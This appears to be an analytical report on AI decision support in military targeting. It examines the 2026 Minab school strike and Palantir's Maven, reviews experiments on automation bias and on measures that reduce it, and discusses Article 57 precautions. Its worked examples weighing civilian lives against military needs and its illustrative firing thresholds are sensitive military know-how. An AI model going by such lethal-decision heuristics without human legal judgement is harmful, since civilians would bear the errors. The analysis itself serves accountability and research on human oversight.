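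The cuts may also have weakened a more basic safeguard, the Pentagon's "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that its staff had been updating the lists until Hegseth shrank the office, and that colleagues knew the information was out of date. If the school was missing from the lists, staff could have checked the target against them, as procedure required, and found nothing wrong.

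### When no alert looks like good news

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why they expected this. No published account describes such a function in Maven before the strike.

On this account, the staff made an omission error because they failed to notice a problem when the system gave no alert. They also acted on a wrong label, which is a commission error, but the label came from the military's database and Maven only passed it on. The staff themselves apparently inferred that a target without a warning had passed a check.

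That inference is sound only if the software checks for the problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are so out of date that a strike would be a mistake. If the software flags 90% of such records and raises no false alarms, about two bad records remain unflagged, so the chance that a given unflagged record is bad falls from 2% to about 0.2%. If the software does not check, the chance stays at 2%. Staff who wrongly believe that it checks would underestimate the danger about tenfold, and they would have no failed alert to make them suspicious.

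The crew of the USS Gettysburg made a related mistake when they drew a conclusion from a missing IFF reply. At Central Command, Maven may have been working as designed, but the staff seem to have misunderstood what it was designed to do. Such a misunderstanding is harder to discover by testing the equipment than a malfunction is.

Training people to doubt a system's recommendations would not necessarily help here. Even an officer who would question a yellow box on a map has nothing to question when a warning fails to appear. The officer would need to know which checks the software has and has not run on a target, and how old the newest evidence is.

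### The warnings that did exist

CNN's July 2026 reporting complicates this explanation. According to Straight Arrow News, CNN's sources said the Pentagon's targeting systems did carry warnings that some records on Iran were outdated and needed review. Three sources said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. One source quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, because it "was obviously old info."

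If a commander saw such a warning on the Minab record and approved the strike anyway, the commander knowingly accepted a risk rather than trusting a machine too much. This would not be an omission error, because the commander had an alert and overrode it.

Both accounts could be true of different people. The older intelligence came from two databases, the Modernized Integrated Database and the newer platform that will replace it, and the published reports don't establish whether the warnings in those databases also appeared in Maven. A staff officer working in Maven might have seen no warning, while a general knew that much of the Iran file was overdue for review. If each assumed that someone else had checked the intelligence, neither would have questioned the target.

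The warnings may also have been too common to be useful under pressure. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 records carried one, including all 20 that were dangerously wrong. Then 93% of the flagged targets would have been valid. To avoid striking the other 20, a commander would have had to check all 300 or leave them out of the first day's strikes. Leaving them out was possible, and although it would have sacrificed some surprise, the school would not have been hit that day.

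The UN mission's conclusions fit CNN's account better than one in which everybody trusted the software. The mission found that American forces aimed at the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. It also found that their failure to update their information went beyond negligence. But the mission had to infer what the American staff knew, and its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's.

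The Pentagon's report could show who saw which warning, but it had not been published by late September 2026. Central Command commissioned the investigation in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

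The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for Minab. President Trump first suggested that Iran had carried out the strike, and in July said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and the White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The public account depends on unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to blame software, staffing cuts or their superiors' haste.

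### Did Maven nominate the school?

Press accounts differ on how much the software did. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude model, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target in Minab. Air Force Times describes Maven in general terms as classifying targets and generating strike packages, which would mean it does more than display a map.

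In Bloomberg's account, which is the most specific, the Minab site was still classified as a Guard facility when it was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and it was later among those recommended for the first day. The Washington Post had already reported in March that the building was on an American target list (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026).

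People had classified the site as military years earlier, and it was already a candidate when it entered Maven, so the software very probably neither found the school nor classified it as military. Maven may have ranked it or moved it into the first day's strikes, but the word "emerged" leaves open whether a program or a person made the recommendation. If software did choose among the candidates, there was no reason for it to rank this one lower, because Central Command had put the Guard's naval division high on its list and the building was recorded as the Guard's. A more accurate ranking algorithm would have produced the same result from the same data.

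### Palantir's reply and the new tools

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the data in Maven and the job of finding flaws in the intelligence are not the company's responsibility, and that nothing shows its software to have been at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

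This reply is compatible with what the officials say. Nobody has reported that Maven malfunctioned, and a program can meet its specification while its users expect more of it. But the reply leaves open whether the screens, the training or Palantir's staff encouraged users to expect more. Former senior military officials now work for Palantir, and some of them have high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running. They would have been well placed to tell users what the software did not check.

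After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a check that Maven had lacked. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and that this had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, because nobody has published how many outdated targets the tools miss or how many valid ones they wrongly flag.

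Whether these tools would have saved the school depends on what information they can access. A record can be wrong throughout and still be consistent, so a tool that checked only the target's file might have found a Guard label, a Guard compound and old pictures that did not contradict them. To find the mistake, it would have needed the 2019 remarks, a recent image or public information about the school.

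The tools also give users a better reason to trust a clean result, which could make them less careful. If staff checked every target themselves and caught 60% of the 20 outdated records, they would miss eight. Adding a tool that catches half, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, would reduce that to four. But if the staff stopped checking because the tool now did it, ten would get through, two more than before Palantir added it.

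### Which check would have been enough?

Several checks could have stopped the strike, though some of them only by prompting another.

| Check | What it could have shown | How it could still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the 2019 remarks into the main database | That the building had become a school | Staff might have left the Guard label in place beside the remarks |
| A recent image of the building | A dividing wall, murals and a playground | A reviewer who expected a base might have explained them away |
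| An online search | The school's name and website | A search for the base's name might not have found it |
| An up-to-date no-strike list | A protected site at those coordinates | Someone had to enter the school first |
| Review by civilian-harm staff | Where civilians were likely to be | The team might have relied on the same records |
| Acting on the warnings about old records | That somebody needed to look again | The warning did not identify the building |

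Correcting the database in 2019 would have been the easiest of these, since it needed only one person with the authority to change the label. It would have protected the school from every later planner, even one in a hurry. But it depended on the analyst's discovery, and the military can't count on somebody happening to notice every such change.

Of the checks available in the last days before the strike, examining a recent image of the building seems the most likely to have caught the error, because it does not rely on earlier records being correct. According to The Times of Israel, the UN mission listed murals, signs and play areas that identified the school, and cited public reports that satellite images from before the strike seemed to show children in the courtyard. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that imagery specialists can compare satellite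 pictures for changes, but that it is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. It adds that without such a comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target.

How staff put the question to the specialist would also matter. Experienced air-defence crews often explained away data that conflicted with their first guess. An analyst who opens a file marked "Revolutionary Guard" could similarly explain away a football pitch by assuming it was for sailors. An analyst who saw the image without the label, and had to write down what the building was for, would be less likely to make that mistake. No experiment has tested this on the Minab images, but one would be easy to run.

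An online search would have been a good second check. The school had a website and had been online for years, according to a visual investigation in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Anyone who knew its name could have confirmed that it was a school.

### The same mistake without AI

Most of the steps that led to the strike could have happened without AI. People classified the site, put the correction where targeting staff would not see it, used old pictures and left out the civilian-harm team. Semafor's sources blamed humans for the strike. The officials Bloomberg quotes also blame people, in part for expecting too much of a program, so the two reports disagree less than Semafor's headline suggests.

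The American military has made a similar mistake before. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement office and had used a flawed method to locate it. None of the databases that staff used to check the target had the embassy's correct location, and the review process caught neither error. Maven did not exist then, but those reviewers were also reassured when an incomplete database showed no problem with the target.

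AI could still have made the Minab strike more likely. It helped staff build target lists faster, so they could prepare more targets in the time they had, and each outdated record on the list added to the risk of hitting the wrong building. The belief that Maven would flag bad intelligence may also have given staff less reason to check it themselves. It is uncertain how much either effect mattered. The Guard's navy was such a high priority that the site would probably have been on a much shorter list too, and staff who spent hours compiling that list by hand might still have copied the old label.

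Software could also have prevented the strike by using information that had been public for years. A computer can quickly compare the coordinates of 1,000 targets with public maps, school websites and recent images, which is tedious for people to do. Analysts could then have examined each building that had a mismatch.

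## Time limits, interface design and training: what reduces error

Before the Minab strike, targeting staff had little time and an outdated record, and some officials say the staff misunderstood what their software checked. Armed forces could try to fix such problems by giving reviewers more time or by changing what the screen displays or how people train.

A measure that makes reviewers reject wrong advice more often may also make them reject correct advice more often, so a good test has to count both. Few tests do, and most participants have been civilians.

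### Time limits

People who are short of time may accept a recommendation without checking it, or ignore it because weighing advice also takes time. Earlier experiments found both reactions, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own experiment involved 28 people who work in pathology, just over half of them with more than 15 years' experience.

Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI program, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

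One kind of genetic test needs a tumour share of at least 25%. The researchers counted a case of automation bias when a participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25%, but the AI's estimate and the participant's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition. In those cases, though, participants were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

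Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias worse but no more frequent. There were too few cases to be certain of either finding. Rough 95% confidence intervals run from a 4-point fall to a 4-point rise in frequency, and from a 4-point fall to a 21-point rise in the size of the error. Some participants would also have changed their estimates after two weeks even without advice, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how many.

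There is stronger evidence that time pressure made people rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant difference. The AI still helped on balance. Hurried participants with the AI were off by 12.2 points on average, compared with 13.6 for unhurried participants without it, although the hurried group may have done better partly because they had seen the images before. Time pressure alone is therefore not a good reason to switch a system off.

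Time pressure may also have different effects before and after AI advice appears. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one of these, Cao and colleagues gave 40 people counting and spatial puzzles. People's answers moved closer to the advice when they had less time to decide after it appeared, and they trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to study the problem beforehand. The effect was weaker for the spatial puzzles. If the same is true of radar tracks, an operator with one minute to decide might do better to study the track for 20 seconds before the software displays its label.

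### Did a 30-second limit triple acceptance of wrong answers?

Gupta (2026) writes in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" of people surrendering to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. The figure comes from Shaw and Nave's Wharton paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). It is correct as an odds ratio, but it does not mean that people accepted three times as many wrong answers.

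Shaw and Nave gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with an appealing wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the appealing wrong one to others. In the experiment on time pressure, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had no limit. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 74.6% of the time without a time limit and 72.3% of the time with one.

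The tripled odds come from a separate analysis that pools the paper's experiments. The figures below for usual conditions follow from the changes that Shaw and Nave report.

| After consulting a chatbot that was wrong, people | Usual conditions | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gave its wrong answer | about 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | about 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and gave another wrong answer | about 6% | 14% |

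The odds compare only the first two rows. They roughly triple, from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1, although acceptance of the wrong answer rises by only about four points. Most of the change comes from people who rejected the chatbot's answer but failed to find the right one. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the real effect could be tiny. Acceptance under the time limit is higher in the pooled analysis than the 72.3% in the direct comparison, perhaps because the pooled analysis leaves out puzzles that people ran out of time to answer.

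The third row matters less in some military decisions than in others. An officer who rejects a wrong target nomination prevents the strike, even without knowing what the building is. But an air-defence operator who rejects the label "missile" for an airliner and then mistakes it for an enemy fighter may still fire.

The time limit may have done more harm when the chatbot was right. People followed its right answers 80.3% of the time without the limit and 67.4% with it. Some of that drop may again be due to people running out of time. Shaw and Nave also found no statistically reliable difference between the limit's effects on how often people followed right and wrong advice.

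More time would not have solved the main problem, since people with no limit still followed about three-quarters of the wrong answers. But without help, people got 46.9% of the puzzles right with unlimited time and 32.6% with 30 seconds. Extra time is probably most useful to reviewers who already intend to work out the answer themselves.

### Why a reliable system's errors are harder to catch

Romeo and Conti, drawing on a review by Lyell and Coiera, report that people trust automation more when it is more accurate, and that automation bias becomes more likely. Suppose a reviewer spends three minutes on each check and so makes 20 an hour. The reviewer will see about two errors an hour if the system is wrong 10% of the time, but only about one every ten hours if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. A reviewer who finds no errors all day will be tempted to stop looking, and gets little practice in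 recognising them.

Even a reviewer who never tires or gets careless will catch a smaller share of a more accurate system's errors. An apparent error is more likely to be the reviewer's misreading when the system is right 99% of the time than when it is right 90% of the time, so the reviewer should demand stronger evidence before overturning the more accurate system's advice.

The table shows how large this effect can be. It assumes that reviewers distinguish right from wrong advice fairly well (a *d′* of 2) and use the best possible standard for overturning it. The evidence column gives that standard as the number of times more likely their observations must be if the advice is wrong than if it is right.

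| System | Evidence needed to overturn | Wrong advice caught | Right advice overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time | 9 to 1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| Wrong 1% of the time | 99 to 1 | 10% | 0.05% |
| Wrong 1% of the time, and accepting wrong advice is 20 times as bad as rejecting right advice | 5 to 1 | 58% | 3.6% |

In the second row, reviewers miss nine in ten of the system's errors, but together with the system they make only about 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases, compared with about 70 in the first row. A low catch rate therefore does not by itself prove automation bias. The catch rate also depends on which mistakes a commander wants to avoid, as the third row shows. If wrongly attacking a building is far worse than leaving a valid target alone, reviewers should overturn advice on much weaker evidence and accept losing about 36 valid targets in every 1,000.

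The table assumes that errors stay equally easy to recognise as they become rarer. But developers may fix the obvious errors first, leaving those that also fool people.

### Judging before the advice appears

Reviewers who answer before they see a label have a judgement of their own to compare it with.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, tested three ways of making people think about an AI's suggestions. The 199 participants chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. In one design, they had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image. In the third, the suggestion appeared only if they asked for it.

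Romeo and Conti report that when the AI was wrong, these designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with screens that only displayed an explanation or the AI's uncertainty. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either kind of screen. Few other measures have reduced acceptance of wrong advice with so little apparent downside. But people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most, and participants liked and trusted the more demanding designs less, so busy officers might look for ways around them.

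Other experiments in the review suggest that the order can matter a good deal. Agudo and colleagues asked 240 people to assess whether defendants were guilty, and those who saw the AI's view first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. When Cabitza and colleagues tested radiologists and cardiologists, showing the AI's diagnosis first improved overall accuracy but made the AI's errors more harmful. When the doctors judged first, some stuck to their answer after the AI disagreed, so judging first could increase wrong rejection of the AI's advice.

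Military evidence is lacking on whether answering before seeing the AI's advice reduces error. The West Point cadets answered first, but so did the civilian comparison group, so that study can't show what difference it made. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation, participants answered first and still deferred to the robot. Answering first probably helps more if people can look at the evidence again.

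The measure suits some jobs better than others. An imagery analyst can write down what a building appears to be before opening the target's file. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, and a 30-second wait would have used up about half of that.

### Confidence scores, explanations and dates

Reviewers could use confidence scores to choose which nominations to check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers have time to check 200. A random 200 would include about 20 of the wrong ones. If the 200 with the lowest scores included 60 of them, reviewers could catch three times as many errors with the same amount of work.

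A confidence score helps only with errors that the software can detect. If a record is outdated but internally consistent, the software may give a wrong target a high score, and staff who check only low scores will not review that target. Buçinca and colleagues' results also suggest that displaying uncertainty prevents fewer errors than making people think first.

The way an interface summarises data can affect how thoroughly people check it. Kupfer and colleagues, whose study Romeo and Conti include, gave 93 people an AI dashboard for choosing job candidates. People examined the information less thoroughly when the dashboard gave one overall score than when it gave separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their decisions were not measurably worse.

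Explanations have not reliably helped people catch an AI's errors. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, coloured maps of what had influenced the AI improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. In another study, 41 people screened chemotherapy prescriptions, and none of the four kinds of explanation tested significantly improved their ability to spot bad recommendations. Vasconcelos and colleagues did reduce overreliance by giving explanations to people solving mazes, in research with 731 participants. They argue that explanations have this effect when a task is hard and the explanation makes the AI's answer easy to check.

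A map of the pixels that led a system to label a building a "command post" explains the label, but it doesn't let a reviewer check who uses the building. The Israeli strike experiments did not settle whether extra source data helps reviewers reject wrong strikes.

The screen could show the date of the newest evidence, which is simpler than an explanation and may be more useful, because a file can be out of date, as at Minab, without containing any contradiction. It could also list the checks the software has not run. The experiments that Romeo and Conti describe tested explanations, scores and the order of advice, but not dates.

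Researchers could test cheaply whether a prominent date helps officers reject outdated targets. They could give officers files on valid and outdated targets, show the date prominently to half of the officers, and compare how many targets of each kind the two groups approve. Reports that commanders overrode warnings about old records on Iran suggest that a visible date will not be enough if nobody has time to act on it.

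### Alternatives and required checks

When a screen shows one answer, the reviewer has to agree or disagree with it. Seeing a list of alternatives reminds the reviewer that the data may have another explanation, but this helps only if the right answer is on the list. A list of "missile", "fighter" and "bomber" does not help a crew recognise an airliner. Seeing several answers may even make reviewers' judgements worse when the model is wrong, as it appeared to in Shi and colleagues' data.

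Considering alternative explanations may be more useful if people then look for evidence that distinguishes between them. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) imagines soldiers whose software flags an odd formation of armoured vehicles. They consider whether it is a feint or is protecting something valuable, then look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit one explanation or the other. Pfaff offers no experiment on whether soldiers would make fewer mistakes this way.

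A rule that requires a particular check applies even when the reviewer suspects nothing. The evidence for such rules is indirect. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people who examined the candidates more thoroughly chose more accurately. Participants checked more when told that the AI could make mistakes, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

Emphasising danger may not help either. Sato and colleagues had 40 people do a tracking task while monitoring an alarm system that was right 70% of the time. The high-risk group trusted it more, whatever its actual reliability. Commanders should therefore not expect staff to become more sceptical just from being reminded that lives depend on them.

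Automation can also weaken checks between colleagues. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, describes NASA experiments with flight crews in an article for the Modern War Institute. Crews whose electronic checklists included automated cues followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists, and talked less before deciding. An armed force could respond by having a second person identify an aircraft before hearing the first person's answer.

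The check must also be able to reveal the likely error. In Gaza, listening for a man's voice could not reveal that the wrong man had the phone. A rule that requires another signature but adds no evidence would probably slow the work and catch few mistakes.

### Feedback and planted errors

Among studies with published figures for both kinds of mistake, Shaw and Nave reported the largest improvement, in their third experiment. They paid 238 people 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Another 212 people got neither pay for accuracy nor feedback.

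| When people consulted the chatbot | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Right advice rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |

With the bonus and feedback, participants were more sceptical of wrong advice and more willing to take right advice, but they were still not good at telling the two apart. If the chatbot had been wrong only 10% of the time, participants responding at these rates would have had a final error rate of about 19% without the bonus and feedback and about 13% with them, so they would have made fewer errors by copying it every time.

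The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and soldiers will rarely get immediate feedback in war. Training can provide it, because instructors know the right answers. Simply telling people how well their trust matches a system's performance seems less effective. Tatasciore and Loft tried this with 160 undergraduates managing simulated uncrewed vehicles, and it did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.

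Planted errors would let crews practise catching mistakes by a system that rarely makes them. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases and instructors add four errors for each real one, crews will meet an error about once in 20 cases. Under the same assumptions as the earlier reliability table, a reviewer who adjusted their standard for overruling the system to suit that rate would catch 32% of errors instead of 10%, but would also overturn 0.7% of correct advice instead of 0.05%. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct advice, crews would have to learn what the system's errors look like.

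In a study described by Romeo and Conti, Nourani and colleagues varied whether 116 people saw an AI's strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors from overreliance but underestimated what the system could do. Many of the Australian officer trainees also reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing a wrong one. Instructors should therefore also include cases where the system is right and the trainee is wrong.

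The planted errors should include targets the system misses. In five experiments on visual search, Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing what the AI had missed than spotting its false alarms. Instructors should probably keep planted errors out of live targeting, because an error that nobody withdrew in time could lead to a real strike.

### Practice without the system

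Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested the idea that unaided practice gives people the skill and confidence to notice when software is wrong. Participants decided whether dark or light cells were more common in each picture. A simulated AI labelled most pictures correctly but always mislabelled those in which 40% of the cells were dark.

In the key experiment, 99 people did the task first alone and then with the AI, while 98 did it in the opposite order. The first group got only 7% of the difficult pictures wrong on their own. When the AI then gave them wrong labels, their error rate on such pictures rose to 37%, the same as for the people who had started with the AI. Although they had done the task well alone, this practice did not measurably protect them from the AI's mistakes.

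About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, but knowing that the system made mistakes does not mean they checked the picture every time. The label appeared together with the picture, so the experiment does not show whether practice would have worked better if people had also had to answer before seeing the label.

The errors grew as people used the AI longer and continued after it was taken away. People who began with the AI still got 33% of the difficult pictures wrong when they worked alone. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the error rate without the AI was 18% for people who had previously used it and 5% for those who never had. An operator who learns from a faulty classifier may therefore be less able to catch its errors later or to do its job if it breaks down.

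Armed forces still have reason to practise without their software. Hay compares this to navigating by map and compass when GPS fails. Such practice may preserve a skill that crews need in an emergency, but Vicente and Matute's results give reason not to rely on it to prevent automation bias as well. Their participants were not military, did the task only briefly and got no feedback on their answers in the main task, so regular practice with feedback might do more.

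### Teaching people about AI

Romeo and Conti conclude that knowing more about AI leads people to rely on it more appropriately. They base this partly on Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey, which is weak evidence of calibration. The later West Point comparison found no clear benefit from knowing more about AI.

General messages about AI may have little effect on people's judgement. In the experiment with 92 radiologists, positive or negative information about the AI did not significantly change their diagnoses. The warning in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment did lead people to check more, perhaps because they could examine the candidates' details themselves.

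Knowledge of the task itself has somewhat better support. Dikmen and Burns had 40 students evaluate loans with an AI's help and gave some of them facts about lending as they worked. Those students relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors, those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with false advice about wounds. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathology staff relied less on the AI, though they may also have ignored some good advice. An imagery analyst may thus gain more from learning how to tell schools from barracks in overhead images than from a course on neural networks.

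Training on a system's weaknesses will need updating as the system changes. Duan and colleagues studied 45 people who analysed reconnaissance photographs with what they believed was an AI. People tended to carry trust over from one AI to another, which they do not usually do with human colleagues. An operator might therefore trust a new version of Maven because the old one worked well, even if the new one fails in different conditions.

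### What military writers recommend

Pfaff argues that a good track record is a reasonable basis for trusting a classifier, because an operator can look at the sensor data and see whether the object is a tank. It is a weaker basis for trusting a plan or a judgement of enemy intent, because a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the analysis behind it. This also limits training with feedback, since a staff officer can't tell from the outcome of a battle whether accepting the AI's plan was a mistake.

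He proposes judging people and software together by whether they make the battlefield easier to understand, help staff form plausible explanations and improve decisions over time. He also recommends displaying uncertainty and giving continuing feedback. Shaw and Nave's results support feedback for tasks with clear answers, but the case for displaying uncertainty is weaker. His wider framework is an argument that still needs tests, which should count how often people wrongly accept or wrongly reject the software's advice.

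An article by Yee-Kuang Heng on decisions to go to war recommends AI education, people who challenge the prevailing view, and institutions with audit trails. The effect of these proposals on error has also not been measured, but audit trails would at least help investigators find out who checked what.

Hay argues that the Army can't assume findings from civilians will hold in combat. He wants experiments at the Army's combat training centres that vary stress, fatigue and pace, and compare confidence scores, ranked lists and coloured indicators. Such experiments could test serving soldiers on realistic tasks while researchers still knew which advice was wrong.

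### The measures compared

In the table, "wrong acceptance" means following wrong advice and "wrong rejection" means overturning right advice.

| Measure | Effect on wrong acceptance | Effect on wrong rejection | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a tight time limit | Little or no clear fall in frequency, though errors may be smaller | May fall | Moderate: two experiments, civilians |
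| First judgement, a wait, or advice on request | Falls | Little change in one test, but people may cling to a first answer | Moderate: several experiments, civilians |
| Displayed confidence | Seems to fall less than with a first judgement | Unclear | Weak: civilians |
| Explanations | No consistent fall, and sometimes a rise | May fall | Moderate: many experiments with mixed results, mostly civilians |
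| Date of the newest evidence | Should fall for outdated targets | Unknown | Reasoning from Minab only |
| Several alternatives | Unclear, and could rise | Unclear | Weak: observational data, civilians |
| Required independent checks | Should fall if the check can reveal the error | Depends on the check | Weak: indirect evidence, civilians |
| Payment with immediate feedback | Falls from 80% to 58% | Falls from 12% to 8% | Moderate: one randomised experiment, civilians |
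| Planted errors in training | Probably falls | Probably rises unless training also includes good advice | Weak: indirect evidence |
| Practice without the system | No protection found | Not tested directly | Moderate: one randomised experiment, civilians |
| General AI education | Unclear | Unclear | Weak: mostly correlations, including cadets |
| Training in the task itself | Probably falls | Unclear | Weak to moderate: small experiment and correlations, civilians |

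## What law and policy require the human to check

The law of armed conflict obliges armed forces to check what they attack, though they can largely choose how to lay out a screen or train a crew. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the rule is probably also part of customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

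The article does not set a minimum review time or number of sources. It applies equally whether an analyst or a program nominated the target.

Lawyers usually judge a decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information that was available, or could reasonably have been obtained, at the time. A commander does not fail this test just because people died after a careful check missed a hidden family, but a commander who never asked for an available image can't use not having seen it as an excuse. By the same reasoning, a commander who relies on software should have some idea of how often it is wrong and in what conditions.

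### What "feasible" allows

Diplomats who drafted the treaty took "feasible" to mean practicable, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf reads this to mean that a force must carry out a check if the civilian lives it would spare outweigh its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff, danger to its own troops or a greater chance that the target escapes. This test is separate from the rule of proportionality, which compares the expected civilian harm with the military advantage of the attack. A force may never attack civilians on purpose, whatever the military drawbacks of sparing them.

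On this reading, the law may require fewer extra checks as a system improves. Wolf compares a system that is wrong about two in ten of the people it proposes with one that is wrong about one in 100. A measure that halves the errors spares ten people per 100 proposals in the first case and one person per 200 in the second. If the measure is equally burdensome in both cases, a force might have to adopt it for the first system but not for the second.

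The time available for each decision is harder to assess, because forces partly choose it. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the reported pace against Iran, leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That assumes one team makes all the decisions, one after another, on the day of the strikes. Twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes per decision, and staff can check fixed targets weeks ahead.

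Defenders cannot extend a deadline set by an incoming missile. But when a commander chooses the deadline, Article 57 arguably applies to that choice too, since the commander is one of the people planning the attack. Even if an officer does everything feasible in the 90 seconds allowed per target, the commander who chose that pace may not have done so. Wolf accepts that states may count slower operations as a disadvantage. Losing surprise or letting a launcher escape would be a real disadvantage, but missing a daily quota is a weak reason to skip a check.

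### A building and a missile

Suppose staff plan to strike a building tomorrow that their software lists as an arms depot. There is a 5% chance that the record is wrong, in which case 40 civilians will be inside. A new drone image would take four hours to get and would reveal 60% of such errors. On average, the check would spare 0.05 × 0.60 × 40 = 1.2 lives. The depot will still be there after four hours, so waiting would do almost no harm, and a reasonable commander would get the image.

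Suppose a ship's crew sees a fast object that could hit them in 90 seconds, and they need the last 30 seconds to intercept it. That leaves one minute, in which it is feasible to read its altitude, send an IFF query, check a flight timetable and broadcast one clear warning. When the minute is up, they have to act on what they know.

How sure they should be depends on what else the object might be. Let *p* be the chance that it is a missile, and suppose a missile that gets through would kill 30 sailors. If the alternative is a civilian aircraft with *N* people aboard, firing saves more lives on average than holding fire when

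30*p* > *N*(1 − *p*)

For a light aircraft carrying two people, *p* has to exceed about 6%. For an airliner carrying 290, as Iran Air 655 did, it has to exceed about 91%. The formula assumes that the interceptor always works, and no court would weigh sailors' lives against passengers' lives this way. But it shows why the crew needs to ask more than whether the aircraft is a threat. In the minute they have, the most useful check is whichever one could rule out an airliner.

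Article 57 protects civilians, so it would not have helped the coalition pilots whom Patriot crews shot down in 2003. Friendly aircraft depend on the rules of engagement and working equipment for their safety.

### Checks that come before the operator's screen

A crew with one minute can't test its IFF equipment or find out how often its software mistakes an airliner for a missile. Somebody has to do that beforehand. Wolf argues that the legal duty covers this earlier work too. He uses +972 Magazine's account of Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that it is accurate. For a program of that kind, people have to settle several matters besides the final approval:

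1. which groups the force may lawfully attack;
2. whether to find their members with people, software or both;
3. which features to treat as signs of membership;
4. how closely a person must match those features;
5. how to identify and locate that person later.

A mistake in any of these can put a civilian on the list. Wolf argues from the purpose of the rule. If the rule covered only some of the steps, a force could investigate a factory thoroughly and then order its pilots to bomb from so high that they could not tell it from a civilian factory nearby.

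The third item needs care because software often relies on proxies. A uniform is a good proxy for being a soldier, but changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant is a poor one, though several poor proxies together may be fairly reliable. Proxies only make it more likely that a person is a member of the group. They don't themselves make the person a lawful target, and someone has to decide how high the probability of membership must be.

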